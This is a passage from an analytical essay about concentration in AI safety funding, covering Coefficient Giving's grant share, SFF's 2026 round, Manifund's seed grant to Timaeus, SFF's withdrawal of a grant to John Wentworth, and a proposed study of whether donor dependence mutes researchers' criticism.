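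Most groups can't have kept Coefficient Giving's share of their funding to half or less in 2025. The other funders in the Bulletin's main table gave about $157 million, so if every grantee had needed to match Coefficient Giving's money from those funders, Coefficient Giving could have granted only that much of its $409 million. Small donors, governments and earned income must have helped some grantees, but they are unlikely to have covered the remaining $252 million.

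SFF's 2026 round partly tests whether it matters who chooses the grants when the donor stays the same. The same SFF recommender reported that most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, had fallen below Open Philanthropy's bar for funding. In 2026 Moskovitz gave about $1.6 million through SFF to three groups in this area, including Dovetail, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But he was also giving far more that year, so a lower bar could explain some of these grants.

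Small independent grants can also start work that a large funder later funds. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 to start Timaeus, which has since merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution. Manifund chose this one success for a fundraising appeal, so it is weak evidence of how often small grants have such results.

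There is less evidence about what researchers feel able to say. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF's organisers also said they did not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Funders can have good reasons for such rules, and a small funder might adopt the same ones. But Tallinn and Moskovitz were both funding that round, so one set of organisers could stop an applicant from getting either donor's money through SFF.

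No published study seems to have measured whether dependence on a large donor makes AI safety researchers less critical. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 would allow a reasonable test. A study could compare what the affected groups published before and after the withdrawal about Open Philanthropy and the companies it supports, using groups that kept their grants as a control. Lightcone would be a poor first example because Habryka was criticising his funders long before they left.
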